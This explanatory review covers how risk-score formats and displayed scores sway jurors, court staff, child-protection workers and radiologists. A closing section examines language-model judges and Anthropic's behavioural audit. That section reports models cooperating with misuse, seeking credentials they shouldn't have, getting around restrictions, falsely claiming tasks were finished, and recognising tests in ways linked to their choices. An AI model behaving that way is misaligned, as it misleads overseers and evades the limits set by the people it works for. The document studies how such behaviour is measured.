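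Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, found that the format of a risk estimate can affect a verdict. Their mock jurors decided whether to commit a man to detention as a sexually violent predator. An expert described his risk at one of four Static-99R levels, in either words or numbers. Higher risk led to more commitment verdicts only when the expert used words. The jurors also seemed to reduce the four levels to "low" and "high".

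### Former jurors who heard "medium risk"

A category can also make a risk seem much larger than it is. Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, asked 155 people who had served on criminal juries to judge how likely a hypothetical defendant was to be violent again. Some learned the reoffending rate the expert expected, some learned only that he was a "medium risk", and some learned only which interventions he needed. The last two groups severely overestimated the chance of violence and gave higher estimates than people who had the rate. Illustrating the rate with examples of base rates or visual aids made no further difference. But the groups didn't differ in the sentences they chose or in their decisions about release.

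In *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?*, Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues (2019) report that 103 former jurors estimated the chance of reoffending at about 40% to 62%, while the expert had put it at 17% within seven years and 31% within ten. Jurors who got numbers rated the risk lowest, but they still overestimated it. A second sample of 199 people, mostly undergraduates, also overestimated the risk, even with various aids to understanding the numbers.

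The overestimates may have more than one cause. A juror who hears "medium risk" and answers 50% has to guess, because the label doesn't correspond to any particular rate. A juror who hears 31% and answers 40% was given the rate and still went above it, perhaps because of a general belief about offenders or something in the description of the crime. Printing the observed frequency beside a label should help jurors interpret the label, but it may do less to change what they believe about offenders.

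The way researchers ask for an estimate also affects the answer. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a 2025 study in Scotland, asked people what probability they took the word "likely" to mean. When members of the public answered with a frequency, 54% put it at 50% or less. When they answered with a percentage chance, only 18% did. Professional forecasters also answered with a frequency, and 53% of them put it at 50% or less. The size of the jurors' overestimates may therefore depend partly on how the question was asked.

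### Why estimates can change when decisions don't

A different estimate changes the decision only if the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the reader's threshold. A juror who would refuse release at any risk above 20% will refuse it whether the estimate is 60% or 40%. An analyst with a 5% threshold who misreads scores as percentages will rightly open the session that scored 62, but will also open one that scored 45, although the observed risk in that score band is only 2.9%.

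Decisions also depend on things other than risk. A juror may choose a sentence mainly for the seriousness of the offence, because a sentence punishes a past crime. In the hearing that Krauss and colleagues simulated, future risk was central to the verdict, and the expert's testimony covered four levels of it. Batastini's group varied the description of a single defendant. These differences could explain why format affected decisions in one experiment and not in the other. But a moderate effect on sentencing could also have gone undetected, because only 155 people were split among several formats.

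In other experiments, wording alone changed decisions. *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) cites one in which people chose commitment more often after reading that someone was 26% likely to be violent than after reading that he was 74% likely not to be. In another, forensic psychologists were less willing to release a patient when the account of his violence was vivid, so expertise doesn't entirely remove such effects.

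### Percentages, frequencies, ratios and graphics

Making Numbers Meaningful, a set of systematic reviews on how people understand health statistics, is the widest survey of this evidence, but it covers only patients and other lay readers. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) draws on 161 articles to assess how format affects people's perception of a single probability.

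| Format | Compared with | How likely the event seems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 in 10" | "10%" or "10 in 100" | More likely | Strong |
| "10%" | "10 in 100" | About the same | Strong |
| 4 coloured icons among 96 white ones | "4%" or "4 in 100" | Less likely | Strong |
| 4 coloured icons alone | "4 in 100" | More likely | Strong |
| "Common", as European regulators define it | The equivalent numbers | More likely | Strong |
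| "10% chance of disease" | "90% chance of no disease" | Disease more likely | Moderate |
| Personal risk with the population average | Personal risk alone | Findings conflict | Insufficient |

The company could truthfully describe a 12.5% risk as "1 in 8", and its analysts would probably take the risk more seriously. If some screens show percentages and others use the "1 in 8" format, reviewers may treat equal risks differently.

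The conflicting findings on population averages are surprising given Hsee's results, since an average is a natural reference point. The difference may be because a percentage already means something to most readers, whereas the exam score meant almost nothing. Hsee and colleagues cite an experiment in which information about the range affected only people's judgements of unfamiliar things. If that holds more generally, reference points matter more for unitless scores than for the probabilities in most health research.

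Far fewer formats affected what people did or intended to do. Ancker and colleagues found moderate or strong evidence of this for only three: "1 in X" numbers, personal anecdotes, and framing an outcome as a gain or a loss. Many of the studies measured only immediate reactions, so they could not have detected later changes in behaviour.

Ratios tend to influence people more than absolute differences do. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed over 100 studies and found that "cuts the risk in half" influenced people more than "reduces risk by 2%". By the same reasoning, "12.5 times the average risk" would probably alarm an analyst more than "12.5%". But this effect can't be assumed in every case, because most of Varela's jurors misread a ratio below one.

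Evidence on whether readers understand a number correctly is weaker than evidence on how large it seems to them. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) rate most findings on recall, classification and calculation as weak or insufficient. An exception is that people calculate better from bar charts with the numbers printed on them than from charts or numbers alone.

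Advice still varies on whether to show risks as frequencies or percentages. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 paper on bone fractures, recommends "X out of 100 people like you" because people find it easier to understand than a percentage. However, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, from 2021, reports that people's impressions of a risk varied least when they saw percentages. Ease of understanding and consistency between readers are different aims, and an organisation that wants its reviewers to agree on what a score means has reason to care about consistency.

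Frequencies have a clearer advantage when readers have to combine a base rate with a test's accuracy. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a 2025 trial, medical and psychology students had to calculate the share of people with a positive test who have the disease. 36.2% got it right with counts of people, compared with 21.6% with odds and likelihood ratios. Nearly two-thirds still failed with the better format, so printing the answer is safer than expecting a reviewer to work it out.

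### Judges, probation officers and clinicians

Professional readers have taken part in far fewer of these experiments. Ruback and colleagues recruited 200 people who worked in Pennsylvania's criminal courts, including 24 judges, 87 prosecutors and public defenders, and 73 probation officers. Each read summaries of six real cases and estimated each offender's chance of rearrest within three years, then saw the offender's score on a 0-to-14 scale and estimated again. Some saw only the total, some also saw which factors had earned points, and some saw the full scale with every possible point.

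The amount of detail had no detectable effect on readers' estimates. Readers also made much the same judgements from a graph of rearrest rates as from a table, apart from small differences in the burglary cases. But everyone saw the rearrest rate for every score, so the experiment tested whether extra detail matters once readers have that rate. It didn't compare a bare score with one that had a reference point.

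The risk information itself had some influence. Participants changed 45% of their estimates, and the average moved towards the observed rate in four of the six cases. The largest change was for a drug offender, whose average estimate fell from 63.7% to 50.1%, although the rearrest rate at his score was only 26%. The final average was above the observed rate in all six cases. The professionals may have had good reasons for this in some cases, since they had read about each offender's work, education and health. They chose sentences only after seeing the scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores changed those choices.

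The participants clearly preferred the full scale to a bare total and ranked graphs above tables, but the format had much less effect, if any, on their judgements. Only 21% of the people invited completed the survey, and Ruback and colleagues note that the sample may have been too small to detect an effect of the level of detail.

A 2018 medical experiment had a similarly weak result. Participants classified cases as low, medium or high risk using a plain, contextualised or grouped display. They were right in 31 of 60 judgements with the plain display, 33 with the contextualised one and 27 with the grouped one. With each display, they mistook about half of the medium-risk cases for low-risk ones.

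Interviews help explain why a percentage may not be enough even for an experienced reader. For *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, Ouaret Sorr and Ryland (2026) asked 15 British doctors and nurses to try a tool that estimates the risk of suicide in the 6 and 12 months after self-harm. Eleven preferred its percentages to labels such as "low risk", which they criticised as misleading and outdated. But the clinicians wanted clearer guidance on interpreting the percentages and found it hard to say what level should cause concern, much like Hsee's traveller, who understands the price but can't tell whether it is high.

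The researchers added an explanation of how many out of 100 patients with the same profile would be expected to die by suicide, and the clinicians liked it. The explanation makes the percentage more concrete but doesn't include a threshold for acting. For this, the clinicians favoured training to help each service set thresholds that suit its patients, capacity and tolerance of risk. Over half thought the tool had underestimated the risk for the more worrying of two fictional patients. The clinicians said they would put their own judgement first when it differed from the tool's estimate, but would reconsider if the estimate was unexpectedly high.

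## How a displayed score changes a reviewer's own judgement

Clinicians can put their own judgement ahead of a tool's estimate only if seeing the estimate hasn't already changed that judgement. Experiments give good reason to think that displayed numbers change it, though a sensible reviewer would want some of that change.

### The anchoring effect

In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65. Participants spun it, then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Those who spun a 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who spun a 65 guessed 45%. Researchers often measure this effect with an anchoring index, which is the difference between the two groups' estimates divided by the difference between the numbers shown. Here it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 36%. An index of 0% means the number had no influence, and 100%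 means the estimates differed by as much as the numbers did.

Expertise doesn't reliably prevent anchoring. In a 2006 study by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, judges rolled loaded dice before choosing a prison sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number chose eight months on average, compared with five for those who rolled a low number.

Psychologists still disagree about whether Tversky and Kahneman were right that people adjust too little from a number they have been shown. Mussweiler and Strack proposed that people first consider whether the number could be right, which brings supporting evidence to mind. On this account, an analyst who sees a score of 62 would remember the suspicious commands in a session more easily than the harmless ones. Frederick and Mochon suggested that a number can change how people use the answer scale without changing what they believe. If so, an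 analyst might write down a higher risk after seeing a high score but make the same decision about the session. Some participants may also take the number as a hint.

### When moving towards a score is sensible

A risk score usually carries some information, so a reviewer would be wrong to ignore it completely. This differs from the wheel of fortune experiment, where the number on the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations and any movement towards it was a mistake.

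Suppose a reviewer and a calibrated score each give a probability, their errors are independent, and neither is too high or too low on average. The combination with the smallest expected squared error gives the score a weight of

w = V_r / (V_r + V_s)

where V_r and V_s are the average squared errors of the reviewer and the score. If the reviewer is typically off by 20 percentage points and the score by 10, the weight is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. If the reviewer is the more accurate one by the same margin, it is 0.2. If both rely on the same records, their errors will tend to coincide and combining them will help less.

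Experimenters can measure the weight a person actually gives a score by asking for an estimate before and after showing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed estimate − first estimate)

A reviewer who starts at 40%, sees a displayed score of 20% and settles on 30% has given the score a weight of 0.5. That weight is too low if the right one is 0.8 and too high if it is 0.2, so the shift alone doesn't prove bias.

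Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can blame poor decisions on bias only if participants had enough information to work out the best response. Participants need to know how the display relates to the outcome and how the researchers will score their answers. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flawed human judgement, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. An experiment that shows a unitless score without explaining how it relates to the outcome can't meet it, because participants can't calculate how far the score should change their judgement.

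### Predicting who will reoffend

Vaccaro and Waldo ran two experiments on this question in 2019, using scores from COMPAS, the tool in the fairness dispute described earlier. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 40 real defendants from Florida, gave each defendant a risk score, and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years.

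In the first experiment, 75 people saw only the profiles, 75 also saw the COMPAS scores, and 75 saw the scores with a warning about possible racial bias. Their yes-or-no predictions were right 54.2%, 51.0% and 53.5% of the time, and the differences could easily be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time, so people who saw its scores could have done much better by following them.

In the second experiment, the researchers lowered each defendant's displayed COMPAS score by 3 points for one group and raised it by 3 for another, keeping scores between 0 and 10. The first group gave the defendants an average risk score of 3.88, and the second gave them 5.96. The displayed scores differed by at most 6 points between the groups, so the 2.08-point difference in people's own scores was at least a third of that gap. The researchers calculated an average anchoring index of 57%.

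These results are compatible. The first experiment measured the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, while the second measured how far people's scores moved. A genuine score may also be close to what people would have said anyway, so showing it changes little, whereas shifting the score by 3 points reveals how much they depend on it.

The second experiment clearly shows that a wrong score leads to wrong estimates, but it is less clear whether it shows bias. Participants had no reason to suspect that anyone had altered the scores, and a sensible person who believed the scores would also have changed their estimates. Participants saw only a number and a risk level, without reoffending rates, so nobody can calculate how much they should have changed their estimates.

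Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, reported that their participants did not anchor on an algorithm's predictions. The researchers asked 531 people online to estimate the chance that offenders from Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. For 25 cases, about half the participants saw the algorithm's probability together with the offender's description. The others gave an estimate first, then saw the probability and could revise their estimate.

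| Estimate | Average distance from the algorithm's probability |
|---|---|
| Made before seeing the probability | 18.8 points |
| Made with the probability visible from the start | 16.1 points |
| Revised after seeing the probability | 13.3 points |

People who judged before seeing the number ended up closer to it than people who saw it from the start, the opposite of what we would expect if seeing it first created an extra pull. Those who judged first may have moved further because their own estimate made the disagreement obvious and the second screen gave them an explicit chance to change it. They also reported revising their estimates in 59% of cases, compared with 36% in the other group.

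Vaccaro and Waldo changed the scores without changing the order. Fogliato and colleagues later changed only whether people saw the score before or after making their own judgement, and found no extra effect of seeing it first. The scores still influenced people in that experiment, as those who judged first then moved an average of 37% of the way to the algorithm's probability.

Participants probably changed their estimates too little. The algorithm was right about 66% of the time, compared with about 57% for participants in each group, and the instructions had explained that its probabilities were well calibrated. The changes in estimates also had little effect on participants' yes-or-no predictions. People who judged first changed only 10% of these predictions, and their agreement with the algorithm rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. One reason is that participants didn't convert probabilities into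 predictions consistently. They predicted a new arrest in about a quarter of the cases where they had put the chance below 50%.

### Giving risk more weight in a decision

A score can also change how much a person cares about risk compared with other aims. A judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial has to weigh the defendant's liberty against the chance of a new crime, and a public lender has to weigh the applicant's need against the chance of default.

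Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this on 2,140 online participants, about half of whom dealt with defendants and half with applicants for home-improvement loans. Only some participants saw an algorithm's risk estimate. The researchers had some participants estimate risk and others make the decisions, because asking people to estimate risk would make them think about it. They used the average estimate for each case as the decision-makers' perceived risk, calculating it separately for participants who saw the algorithm's estimate and those who didn't.

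With the algorithm, people's estimates of the chance that a loan applicant would default fell from 38.5% to 24.3% on average and became more accurate. Lower estimates should have led to fewer rejections, but the rejection rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. When people perceived a 30% risk of default, the fitted chance of rejection rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. In simulations where the algorithm changed only the risk estimates, the rejection rate dropped to 14.9%, but it was 23.2% when the simulations also included the change in how people weighed risk.

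In decisions about defendants, by contrast, participants who saw the algorithm's estimates were about 6 percentage points less likely to detain someone at a perceived risk of 30% and almost 9 points more likely at 60%. In the simulations, this greater weight on risk lowered detention rates for both black and white defendants but widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Participants didn't seem to notice the change, and those who had seen the estimates expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

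The loan result depends on the assumption that decision-makers perceived the same risk as estimators. The estimators earned a bonus for accuracy and answered on the same percentage scale as the algorithm, so they may have followed it more closely than the decision-makers did. If the decision-makers still thought the risk was higher than the estimators did, they would look more cautious than they were. Either way, better estimates didn't lead to the expected increase in loans.

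### Child-protection workers who saw wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caused child-abuse hotline workers to see some wrong risk scores, which researchers couldn't ethically have shown them on purpose. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, these workers decide whether to send an investigator. From August 2016 they also saw a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would enter foster care or be the subject of another report. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

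*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares recalculated scores with the ones workers had seen. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, workers sent investigators in almost 60% of the cases where the true score was higher, and in about 30% of the others. They seem to have been right often, since more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

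If the foster-care prediction reached 18, the screen displayed a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. Workers investigated only 66% of the reports with this label, and 57% of those given it by mistake. They investigated reports that should have had the label at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

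The workers gave the tool some weight. After it was introduced, the investigation rate for reports that deserved the label rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed around 45%.

This is strong evidence that experienced people can make good decisions despite wrong scores, but weaker evidence that they notice the errors. A worker who relied mainly on the phone call and the family's records would have investigated more of the underscored cases without thinking the score was wrong. Conditions were also favourable, because workers could open the correct records behind the faulty inputs and had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. Newer workers might depend on it more. De-Arteaga and colleagues had only past records, so they couldn't test which of these conditions mattered.

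Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, later tested a similar tool in a field experiment in Colorado. They randomly assigned the families for whom social workers could see a score from 1 to 20. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and teams of about five workers discussed each report. A corner of the screen also showed the predicted chance that the child would enter foster care within two years, which was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20.

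Children whose families were in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm based on hospital records was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Teams carried out about as many investigations as before and did not investigate more of the children with high scores, so a score can apparently help even when decisions don't move towards it. The teams' discussion notes suggest that the score saved them time on family history and let them concentrate on what had changed in the family and what the caller had reported.

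Neither study isolates the effect of showing a frequency beside the score. In Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial, teams saw either both the score and the foster-care percentage or neither, and they seem to have discussed only the score. The Pennsylvania analysis compared right and wrong scores, not different displays. The Colorado trial also didn't test wrong scores, so it can't show whether seeing "14%" beside a faulty score of 15 would make a worker more likely to question it.

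### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists in a recent British experiment did much worse when their software missed a cancer. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the national breast-screening programme examined 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 with it at least six weeks later. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The software, made by Lunit, marked any region that it scored at 10 or more on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

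| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the software missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 false alarms by the software | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

In an eye-tracking study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on the missed cancers when they had AI (0.44 compared with 0.47). This fits a pattern known as automation bias, in which people accept what an automated system suggests and neglect evidence against it. Automation bias can cause errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they act on a false alarm.

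The readers made more errors of omission but fewer of commission. Their specificity on the false alarms was higher with AI than without it, so they weren't simply following the software's marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software marked three regions, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The readers may have found a 35 reassuringly low on a scale that runs to 100, even though the software had marked the region as suspicious.

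A change between rounds unrelated to the AI could also explain the result, because every reader worked without AI first and no group read the images twice without it. If readers had become less inclined to recall women in the second round for any reason, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as they did here. But a fall from 71% to 39% is large for that explanation alone. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also reports that the readers had limited experience with AI.

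*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists invented suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that when a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

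Experience offered more protection in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans as unremarkable, but only 23% when the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Like the British readers, they seem to have been able to dismiss something the software had marked. It is harder to notice something the software has left unmarked, because nothing prompts the reader to look again.

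Radiologists can still do better with AI overall. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that AI support made radiologists more accurate at detecting breast cancer. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which AI raised the detection rate of general radiologists to about that of specialists. The net effect depends on how often the software misses a cancer. If readers lost 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers it misses, they would have to gain 17 points on the others to break even in the British test set, where it missed 35% of cancers. If it missed 10%, a gain of less than 4 points would be enough.

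### Judging before seeing the score

The most common advice is to make a judgement before looking at the score. Pesapane, a radiologist, argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that this is the protection against anchoring on somebody else's answer that takes the least effort. That is an opinion, and the experimental evidence is mixed.

In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, people who judged defendants first and then saw the algorithm's estimate made the most accurate predictions of any group. Fogliato and colleagues found no such advantage. Accuracy was 57.6% for people who judged first and 57.4% for those who saw the probability from the start. Judging first also took longer, at 14.9 minutes for the 40 cases compared with 11.4.

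A displayed score can make a good judgement worse, even when the person has already made their own estimate. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed the data from Green and Chen's earlier experiment. In 36% of cases, a person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. After people saw the algorithm's estimate, 32% of those better estimates got worse.

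These experiments used real algorithmic estimates, so they don't show whether judging first protects people from a badly wrong score. Judging first does provide a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the score. An organisation can use that record to measure how much its reviewers change their judgements after seeing the score and whether the changes help. The record also makes possible the separate calibration that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proposed.

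### Showing the score only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen tested software that controls when an algorithm's estimate is shown. Participants first estimated the chance that a defendant would break the terms of release before trial. The software then showed the algorithm's estimate only if a model trained on 6,250 earlier predictions classified it as likely to be more accurate than the participant's. The 1,096 participants each assessed 50 defendants. One of the two main measures of accuracy, the quadratic score, equals 1 minus the Brier score, and the table shows it in that converted form.

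| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Brier score | Average weight of advice | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.281 | | 53% | 36% |
| After every first estimate | 0.230 | 0.32 | 38% | 42% |
| At random | 0.245 | 0.77 | 39% | 44% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.219 | 0.81 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.175 | 0.79 | 20% | 38% |

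Showing the estimate selectively gave slightly better predictions than showing it every time. The algorithm alone had an even better Brier score, about 0.20. The last row is an upper limit, because the researchers used the actual outcomes to decide when to show the estimate.

People gave the estimate more than twice as much weight when they saw it only sometimes, even if it appeared at random. They may have paid more attention to it because it was rare, or taken its appearance as a sign that their first answer was wrong. An organisation that shows scores selectively should therefore expect reviewers to follow the ones they see, including the wrong ones. The selective display also had the highest false negative rate, at 51%. A child-protection agency or a company looking for harmful AI sessions might reject it for that reason, despite its better overall results.

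Timing is simpler to vary. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the 2025 mammography study's researchers are comparing AI output that appears as soon as a radiologist opens an examination with output that appears only on request.

### Warnings, training and feedback

There is little evidence so far that warnings help. Vaccaro and Waldo tested one that followed wording recommended by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. It did not make participants' predictions more accurate, and those who saw it did not mention it when explaining how they had used the scores. But the warning was about racial bias, and the researchers didn't combine it with altered scores, so a specific warning such as "this score is missing the family's history" might work better.

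Feedback could help reviewers learn when to trust a score. Fogliato and colleagues told participants the true outcome of each of the first 14 cases, but everyone received this feedback, so the experiment didn't measure its effect. Noti and Chen provide indirect evidence. People who saw the algorithm's estimate only in selected cases made a first estimate at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 62% of cases, compared with 52% for people who never saw it. The first group seems to have learned something about judging defendants from the estimates, but reviewers would learn the wrong lesson from faulty ones.

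Explaining the AI's advice may also reduce its influence on reviewers. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* describes an experiment in Milan in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI advice. Without an explanation, the wrong advice led to automation bias in 36% of those cases. Showing a map of the areas that had influenced the AI roughly halved that figure. Pesapane warns that such a map can also make a wrong assessment more convincing. Six readers at one hospital are too few to establish whether explanations help overall.

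For mammography, Taib and colleagues recommend changing the software as well as how readers use it. They want vendors to set thresholds that minimise missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. However, cases with more marks took longer to read in their experiment, with a median of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. In an editorial on the study, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its software on a separate set of local cases, since even experienced readers who are used to the software performing well may overlook a change in its performance after an update.

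## Safety scores given by language-model judges

AI companies' safety tests produce more transcripts than people have time to read, so the companies often have a second language model, the judge model, score them. The judge receives a transcript and a rubric, a written description of what to look for, and returns a number. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) describes a typical setup. The judge receives a question, an answer and a list of qualities such as accuracy and depth, and ends its reply with a whole number from 1 to 10. A program extracts the number, or calls the judge again if the reply doesn't contain one. The judge's output is partly random, so the same answer can get a 6 on one call and a 7 on the next.

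The company then averages the scores over all the transcripts. Suppose a judge scores 100 transcripts for deception, where 1 means none and 10 is the worst, and the average is 1.4. At least three very different sets of scores could produce that average.

| Scores of 100 transcripts | Average | Highest score | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 score 1, 5 score 9 | 1.4 | 9 | 5% |
| 90 score 1, 10 score 5 | 1.4 | 5 | 0% |
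| 60 score 1, 40 score 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 0% |

The first model seriously deceives someone in one conversation out of 20, while the third is never more than slightly misleading. A company might well release the third and hold back the first. The averages are equal because a 9 is eight points above the minimum and a 2 is one point above, so one transcript with a 9 counts as much as eight with a 2. This weighting is arbitrary, since nobody has shown that the steps on a judge's scale are equal.

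A confidence interval can help tell these cases apart. With 4,100 transcripts, the 95% interval around the 1.4 would be about ±0.05 for the first pattern and ±0.015 for the third, because the first pattern's scores are more spread out. But few readers will infer the spread from the interval, and the share of transcripts above a described level is much easier to understand.

### Anthropic's behavioural audit

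Anthropic tests each new Claude model with what it calls an automated behavioural audit. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, describes the procedure. An investigator model probes the model under test using one of about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. The investigator can write the tested model's standing instructions, play the user, make up tool results, rewind the conversation and write replies as if the tested model had given them. In some sessions the tested model also has real tools on an isolated computer. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, including fraud and warmth.

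Each model goes through about 4,100 sessions. For Mythos 5.1, the judge was an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and the investigators were Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards.

The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. The average for a dimension therefore depends on the share of scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave in that way. Suppose a model averages 5 for fraud in scenarios that invite fraud and 1 in the others. Its overall average is 1.2 if 5% of the scenarios invite fraud and 1.8 if 20% do, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic warns that the scores are "often difficult to interpret in absolute terms" and that they are mainly useful for comparing models.

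Another result in the same card shows how large the effect can be. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to count training episodes in which a model used or looked for passwords and other credentials that it shouldn't have had. The classifier flagged no Mythos 5.1 episodes in a fixed set of older training environments, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes in the model's full training mix, which included newer environments.

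Using the same scenarios for every model makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking can still depend on the mix of scenarios. For example, if model X is worse at resisting misuse by people and model Y is worse when acting on its own initiative, which one ranks as safer can depend on how many scenarios test each weakness.

| | Misuse scenarios | Own-initiative scenarios | Average if 70% are misuse | Average if 30% are misuse |
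|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Model Y | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.15 | 2.35 |

Y looks safer with the first mix and X with the second. In the card, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on "misaligned behavior", a score that covers both kinds of scenario. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. The order of these two models might also have been different with fewer misuse scenarios. The score for a single kind of behaviour is more useful to a buyer who worries mainly about that kind.

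The mix also changes over time. The web page *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes an earlier version of the audit with 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, reports that Anthropic has broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. A reader therefore can't compare averages from different cards, only scores from models that went through the same scenarios with the same judge.

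Averages are also a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model did something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, an audit of 4,100 sessions would have about a 66% chance of missing it. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of sessions could characterise such behaviour well. Its monitoring of the model's use inside the company found that the model got around restrictions to reach a user's goal in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. Unlike an audit average, this rate lets someone planning a million similar completions estimate that there will be fewer than 100 such cases, if the monitoring catches most of them.

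### How outsiders have read the scores

In July 2026, Anthropic described Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the audit because its scores were better than those of three earlier models. Comparing models in this way is the use the company recommends for the scores. Quartz (2026) reported that, according to the audit, Opus 5 had shown "the fewest instances of deceptive outputs". An average score can't establish that, because it doesn't count instances. In the table of 100 transcripts, the first model has five transcripts above the minimum and the third has 40, but their averages are the same. Anthropic notes on its charts that a lower number means a lower "rate or severity", so a reader can't tell which of the two went down.

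Like most AILuminate grades, a ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is safe enough. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it had the best audit scores of any model so far, but it could have ranked first with an average deception score of either 1.1 or 4. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews these cards, complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about a similar gap in the company's tests for biological risk. The numbers go up with each model, Anthropic decides that they are still too low to cross its threshold, and readers don't learn what number would cross it. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision. The objection applies at least as well to the audit, where the numbers have less meaning on their own.

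The card for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, describes the levels of one score, for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model with tools for examining Mythos 5.2's internal workings reviewed transcripts from the audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A 1 meant no sign of awareness, 2 to 5 meant weak evidence or awareness that was unconnected to the model's actions, and 6 or more meant that awareness was linked to a concrete choice. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or above for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

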